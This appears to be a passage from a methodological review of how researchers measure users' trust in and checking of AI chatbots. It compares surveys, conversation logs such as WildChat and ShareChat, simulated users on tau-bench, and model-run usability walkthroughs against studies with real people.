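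Feedback is the least realistic part of these experiments. The man with the sore back would feel no different after taking his aspirin at the wrong time, so he may never learn of the mistake, and his trust would stay high. Researchers can test how much feedback matters by withholding it from some participants, or by giving it only for errors that users would eventually discover in real life.

Diary and field studies follow people's ordinary use over weeks. A user might record each answer she acted on, how likely she thought it was to be right, and whether she checked it. Experts could later judge the answers, which would show whether her estimates became more accurate. However, filling in the diary might prompt her to check more often than usual.

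Another problem is that people who lose trust in an assistant tend to stop using it. Suppose 70 users rate their trust at 4 out of 5 and 30 rate it at 2, for an average of 3.4. If the 30 leave the study, the average rises to 4 although nobody's trust has changed. Researchers therefore need to follow the same individuals and, if possible, keep surveying those who have stopped using the assistant.

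It also helps to measure general trust separately from reactions to a particular conversation. *Talk2AI* gave participants a trust questionnaire as one step of the study and five feedback questions immediately after a ten-turn conversation. If a bad conversation lowers only the feedback ratings, the user may regard it as an exception, but if it also lowers general trust later on, it has changed what the user expects from the system.

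### Do trusting users check less?

Researchers who study trust often assume that people who trust a system more will check it less. Pyae tested this in a survey of 153 people, two-thirds of whom used chatbots every day. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statements "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". About 37% agreed that they generally trusted the answers, and 67% agreed that they double-checked.

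The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01, with a plausible range from −0.15 to 0.17. Pyae concludes that checking is a routine, like proofreading, rather than a sign of distrust. Participants' comments fit this conclusion. One wrote that they usually trusted the chatbot but "always check the response". When asked what they always checked, 68% chose facts, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. Someone who checks facts but accepts creative ideas without checking them could reasonably report both trust and frequent checking.

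Trust and checking may still be linked, despite the first figure. Five participants gave the same rating to all ten statements, which pushes every correlation upwards. Without them, the correlation between trust and checking was −0.12, with a range from −0.28 to 0.04. Measuring each attitude with a single statement also makes a correlation look weaker than it is. If each statement had a reliability of 0.6, the true correlation would be about −0.20 (−0.12 / 0.6), and the lower end of the range would be −0.47. Trusting users could therefore still have a fairly strong tendency to check less. The participants were mostly young students in technical subjects, who may be more used to checking than other people.

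People's reports of their own checking are also unreliable. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people said in 64% to 72% of cases that their answer was based on reading the linked sources, but they opened a link in only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the links' titles, and others may have wanted to seem careful. If people exaggerate their checking by different amounts, a survey could easily miss a real relationship between trust and checking.

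Yazan and colleagues recorded checking directly and did find that people who trusted chatbots more checked less. Their participants had little at stake, whereas some of Pyae's were describing their study or work, so each result may be right for its own setting. But the recorded behaviour is better evidence than the survey for judging whether trust reduces checking.

The survey also compares different people, while the assumption is often about how one person treats different answers. A careful student may check more than a careless one regardless of how much each trusts the chatbot, and the same student may still check less when an answer seems certain. Participants who reported searching the internet more after a doubtful reply varied their checking in this way. A better test of the assumption would ask each person to estimate their confidence in many answers and record which ones they checked.

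Researchers can look for signs of checking in people's eye movements as well as in the pages they open. In *RelEYEance*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked where people looked as they dealt with alarms suggested by an AI. Eye movements related to checking differed between appropriate reliance, overreliance and under-reliance, and in a second study the researchers could detect overreliance and under-reliance while people were still working. Eye tracking could also detect someone checking an answer by rereading the instructions on the same screen, which click logs would miss.

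## Can conversation logs and simulated users replace studies with people?

Studies with people are slow. Bean and colleagues published their medical study more than a year after collecting the last conversation. Paying participants cost little, at £2.25 each or about £2,900 in total. But seven doctors wrote and assessed the scenarios, and the team replaced 98 participants because the models failed to respond. For a developer who changes models every few months, the delay probably matters more than the money.

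Researchers can avoid recruiting participants by using conversation logs or simulated users. Conversation logs contain what people wrote to a chatbot for their own purposes, with no experimenter present. Simulated users are language models that play the part of the user, so a developer can test a new assistant as soon as it is ready.

### What people write after an answer

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of messages, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had shared publicly, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who had agreed to take part. A language model gave each reply one of these labels:

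- **Accepting:** the user carries on without visibly questioning the answer.
- **Checking:** the user asks for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?"
- **Challenging:** the user says that the answer is wrong or proposes a different one.
- **Not qualifying:** the answer contained nothing to check, or the reply did not engage with it.

Checking or challenging, which Biswas and Lin call scrutiny, made up 28.7% of the 368,644 qualifying replies. But among conversations with at least five qualifying replies, the top tenth had scrutiny rates above 70%.

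Users who had just questioned an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one. This difference nearly vanished when the researchers compared replies within the same conversation, so most of it came from differences between conversations. That fits the browser records of Yazan and colleagues, in which particular people made a habit of checking. However, a difficult task or a poor model could also lead a user to object many times in one conversation.

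The logs also show how chatbots present evidence. In the qualifying pairs, software flagged 31.9% of answers for attribution language, such as a mention of research or experts, but only 1.33% contained an explicit web address. This ratio of 24 to 1 is probably too high, because a reviewer who read about 20 of the flagged answers found attribution language in only 67% of them. Correcting for this would reduce the ratio to about 16 to 1. The ChatGPT and Gemini conversations also have no separate field for sources, so any links that the product displayed beside the text are missing.

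### What a transcript leaves out

The man's question about aspirin and ibuprofen could end in five ways, from following the right answer to doubting a wrong one and asking a pharmacist. In any of these cases he could close the chat without replying, and Biswas and Lin would exclude the exchange because they left out answers without a reply. If he instead wrote "And is paracetamol safer?", his reply would count as accepting the answer in all five cases. The transcript does not show whether he checked elsewhere or what he did with his tablets.

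The scrutiny rate also doesn't account for whether answers were right, so it can't measure how well users detect errors. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and users question 287, they might have questioned all 200 wrong answers and 87 right ones, or 287 right answers and no wrong ones. Experts could judge a sample of the answers so that researchers could compare scrutiny of right and wrong ones, but this would still miss users who checked without mentioning it. Logs of clicks and pasting, like those Liu and colleagues recorded, capture more of this checking, but public chat collections don't include them.

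The labels are only partly validated. A reviewer who could not see the model's labels examined 200 replies for each of the three qualifying labels and 50 replies labelled as not qualifying. The reviewer's judgments matched the model's for 81% of the accepting replies, 89% of the checking replies, 92% of the challenging replies and 92% of the non-qualifying replies.

These errors probably make the scrutiny rate too low. A reply wrongly labelled as accepting should either be counted as a check or challenge, or be excluded because it did not qualify, and either correction raises the rate. Taken at face value, the audit implies a true rate between roughly 29% and 44%. The range could be wider because only one person did the audit. A second reviewer might distinguish checking from challenging differently, for example in "Are you sure? I thought it was eight hours", which counts as challenging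 because it offers another answer.

Logs are not necessarily more current than experiments, either. The newest conversations Biswas and Lin studied date from October 2025, about a year before their paper. Companies have newer logs, but outside researchers usually can't see them.

### Whose conversations are in the logs?

People who share a conversation publicly may differ from those who use a free research service, and may share only their more interesting chats. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, measured how different such collections are. They hid the chatbots' answers, removed telltale marks such as privacy tags, and trained a program to identify which collection each conversation came from. Its accuracy was 53.3% with seven collections, compared with 14.3% by chance, and 90.3% when the only options were ShareChat and the release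 of WildChat that Biswas and Lin used.

Differences in topic explain little of this. When Suh and Chang selected conversations from three pairs of other collections to have the same mix of topics, purposes, follow-ups and lengths, accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points. Researchers therefore can't substitute one collection for another just by balancing topics.

Findings about scrutiny can also depend on which collection of logs is used. When answers displayed the model's reasoning, users in ShareChat challenged them more often than they checked them (a checking-to-challenging ratio of 0.88), while users in WildChat did the reverse (1.16). A researcher with access to only one collection would have reported a clear result that the other contradicts.

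### How closely do simulated users resemble people?

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with real people on 165 tasks from tau-bench. In these tasks, a customer asks an agent for help with something such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. Normally a language model plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the same role with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, and then tested 31 language models as customers.

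Their User-Sim Index runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four of them compare behaviour. For each habit, such as the share of messages with a polite word, the researchers calculate:

Similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (simulator's value + people's value)

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people used them in 15.3% of theirs, so its similarity on politeness is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3 ≈ 48. The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeded with the simulator and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings they gave the agent afterwards. The table shows the scores for DeepSeek-V3.1, the highest-scoring simulator, and for separate groups of people compared with one another.

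| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Style of writing | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Amount and timing of information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Uncertainty and clarifying questions | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reactions to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **76.0** | **92.7** |

The gap is largest in style and smallest in the agent's success rate. A developer who needs only the success rate may therefore find this simulator more useful than its overall score suggests, while one who needs ratings should find it less useful.

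The formula's style score includes how often messages contain a dash, so a simulator could score closer to people by changing its punctuation. If people do something in 1% of their messages and a simulator never does it, the similarity is 0, even though the rates differ by only one percentage point. The behavioural scores compare averages, so a simulator whose customers were all equally polite could get full marks for politeness even though real customers vary.

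### An easier kind of customer

Zhou and colleagues found differences in all four kinds of behaviour. Simulated customers wrote longer and more uniform messages than people did. Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

Simulated customers also tended to give more information, and sooner. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the human customer wrote only "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The human needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three.

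As a simulated user, GPT-4o also hedged twice as often as people, in 14.6% of its messages. UserLM-8B, a model trained specifically to imitate users, hedged in only 3.0% of its messages and used words expressing certainty about ten times as often as people.

Finally, when something went wrong, human customers complained or repeated themselves, while simulated ones tended to politely suggest another approach. When the agent brought up the wrong flight booking, one person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating a customer, apologised and agreed to add bags to a booking that the agent had just said did not match. The statistics measure this behaviour less directly, because they count words of frustration or changes of plan anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent had made an error.

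These habits probably make the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people but did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with some of the best. It succeeded less often with the four models trained to imitate people than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the instructions rather than to greater realism.

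More capable models did not reliably simulate users better, and telling a model to behave like a person did not solve the problem. In a test on 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But its hedging rose from 7% to 13%, more than twice the 6% for people, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

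The true gap may be larger than these figures. Zhou and colleagues kept only the human conversations that passed a quality screen by GPT-5. An author checked 51 of GPT-5's decisions and considered 40 of the conversations good, but GPT-5 had rejected six of those 40. If it tended to reject blunt or careless customers, the people who remained would resemble simulators more closely than real customers do. The participants were also acting, and someone who has really lost a refund may be less patient.

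### When the benchmark and the customer disagree

tau-bench decides whether the agent succeeded by comparing the final state of a database with the expected one. The people who had played the customers often disagreed with the result. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark counted as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it counted as successes. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were almost the same in both groups.

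Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's reward misses what users care about. They are clearly right about the quality of the conversation, but the disagreement over task success could also mean that the customers were wrong. The customers saw the agent's messages but not the correct database entries, so they might have believed a false confirmation. When customers reported that the agent had refused because of company policy and explained why, the benchmark recorded a success in 81% of cases. Most of those refusals were therefore probably correct, even though the customers did not get what they had asked for. Known faults in tau-bench's tasks add further doubt. An expert would need to read the disputed conversations to count the successes the benchmark missed and the errors the customers missed.

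Having a language model fill in the questionnaire doesn't solve this problem. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points more humanlike than people did on a scale with only three steps, and 0.83 points higher on willingness to use it again. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was complete. A developer who relied on its ratings would think customers were much happier with the agent than they were.

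### Does it help to train the simulator on real conversations?

Training a model on logs should make it write more like the people in them. Suh and Chang show that the choice of logs then affects the test. They trained a separate simulated user on each of their seven collections and gave all of them the same 100 maths problems to solve with two assistants, Qwen2.5-14B and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Each user had to write short messages and could not copy the problem, so the facts emerged gradually. These are the results for three of the collections:

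| Conversations used to train the simulated user | Qwen's success rate | Llama's success rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, early release | 9.6% | 10.0% | −0.4 |
| ShareChat | 26.8% | 22.0% | 4.8 |
| ShareGPT, another collection of shared chats | 24.8% | 14.4% | 10.4 |

With one simulated user the two assistants look equally good, and with another Qwen is clearly better. The order reversed in only one of 14 comparisons on maths and programming, and that difference was well within the margin of error. The choice of training data therefore mainly changed how large Qwen's lead appeared. Suh and Chang didn't have people solve the same problems, so we don't know which simulated user was most accurate.

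Two experiments used both human and simulated users, so the two can be compared directly. Bean and colleagues repeated their medical study with GPT-4o as the patient, in 300 conversations. They told the model that it had no medical knowledge and should use plain language, but it still did better than the human participants. It chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

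The simulated patients also varied less than people do. The researchers ran ten conversations for each of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, and in 26 of the combinations the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. Where simulated patients did 10 points better on the course of action, people using the same chatbot did about 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated patients' results and people's.

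Chang and colleagues had more success in *ChatBench* after training GPT-4o on their participants' conversations. They used 60% of the exam questions for training and the rest for testing, then compared simulated and human accuracy on each test question:

| Method of predicting people's accuracy | Correlation when people used GPT-4o | Correlation when people used Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user without training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
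| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| No user: the assistant answers the full question | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Training clearly helped, partly because the untrained simulator rarely made human mistakes and greatly overestimated people's accuracy. But the comparison with the last row, a test with no user, is more important. The untrained simulator predicted people's results less well than that test did, and for Llama even the trained one was only slightly better. The simulator was also trained on conversations with the same two assistants, so the experiment did not test whether it could predict results for a new assistant, which is what a developer usually needs.

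### Can a model take the place of a usability tester?

In a cognitive walkthrough, a tester works through an interface screen by screen to find places where a newcomer might get lost. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) compared ten people with GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a language-learning app and a travel app. Each person tried six tasks on one of the apps and explained their choices aloud.

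| | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 88.2% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Average steps in completed tasks | 10.4 | 7.6 | 7.5 |

The models found fewer of the problems because they were better than people at using the apps. People identified ten points where a user might go wrong, while 16 runs of the two models found three in total. When several buttons looked plausible, people often tried each one to see what was there, but the models chose the most likely one. People also misremembered where they had seen a feature. The models received a full record of every earlier screen and instructions to weigh the options before choosing, so the set-up prevented some of the mistakes people make.

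Zhong and colleagues then asked the models to rate how confusing each screen was as they went along. When GPT-4 called a screen confusing, the odds that a person had also found it confusing were 5.5 to 7.5 times as high as for other screens. For Gemini, they were 2.2 to 5.5 times as high. The ratings were less reliable when the models saw single screens without doing the walkthrough. A model is useful for listing screens to examine, but these odds don't show how many of the ten problems it would find or how many false alarms it would raise. The researchers had designed the tasks around likely problems, and most of the testers were aged 18 to 23.

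Some tools go further and have a model complete the usability questionnaire. *Avenir-UX* (Tan, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses a website, rates the ease of each step and then fills in the System Usability Scale. In the paper's only case study, the tool tried to check whether a US national park campsite was available and gave the booking site 55 out of 100. Its ratings fell to 1 out of 7 when the page did not respond to its clicks. The site may have been faulty, or the software may have clicked in a way that no person would. The study had no human testers, so it can't show which. The questionnaire also asks how confident the user felt, and a model's answer is at best a prediction of what a person would say.

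Walkthroughs suit apps with a fixed set of screens. In a chatbot, they could test whether people can find the microphone button or the list of sources, but not whether people understand an answer.

### How a small human study can check the cheaper methods

| Question | Logs | Simulated users | People in a study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do people ask, and how often do they object? | Yes, for the people in that collection | No | Only for the tasks in the study |
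| Can the assistant cope when facts arrive gradually? | Partly, if experts judge the answers | Yes, as a first test | Yes |
| How often will it succeed with real users? | Only if somebody can judge success | Only after a comparison with people | Yes |
| Do people notice wrong answers? | Only when they say so | No | Yes, with seeded errors |
| Do people understand the answer, and is their trust calibrated? | No | No | Yes |

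Some of the human studies can be small. Zhong and colleagues' sessions with ten testers took about nine hours and cost $250 in payments, and the testers found seven more problems than the models did. For comparisons between agents, Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full set of tasks with simulated users, then having people do a smaller set that covers every subject and includes both easy and hard tasks. Researchers should report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulated users.

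A small study with people can show that a simulated success rate is far too high, but comparing two similar assistants requires a larger study. If an assistant succeeds in 64 of 100 conversations with people, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, which is enough to show that a simulated success rate of 78% is too high. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point difference between two assistants, researchers would need about 360 human conversations with each.

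Researchers can also use the human results to correct the simulated ones. Suppose an assistant succeeds on 78% of 1,000 tasks with a simulated user. People then try 100 of those tasks, chosen at random, and the assistant succeeds on 64% of them, compared with 77% of the same 100 with the simulated user. The simulated result was 13 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 tasks is 65%. The correction applies only to that assistant, because the gap between simulated and real users might be larger or smaller for another one.

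How much the simulation adds depends on how well it predicts people's results on each task. With a correlation of 0.63, like that of the trained simulator in *ChatBench*, testing 100 tasks with people and adding the simulation would be at most as informative as testing about 166 tasks with people alone (100 / (1 − 0.63²)). With the untrained simulator's correlation of 0.41, the equivalent would be about 120 tasks.

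The most useful check on logs is to ask a random sample of users what they did after the conversation. Some users whose replies were counted as acceptance will have checked the answer elsewhere, and others will have acted on it immediately. If experts also judge whether those answers were correct, researchers can estimate how often people accepted errors. Because people tend to exaggerate how much they check, researchers should also record the pages that a few volunteers open. They should survey users only after they have had time to act, since asking earlier might prompt them to check an answer they would otherwise have accepted.
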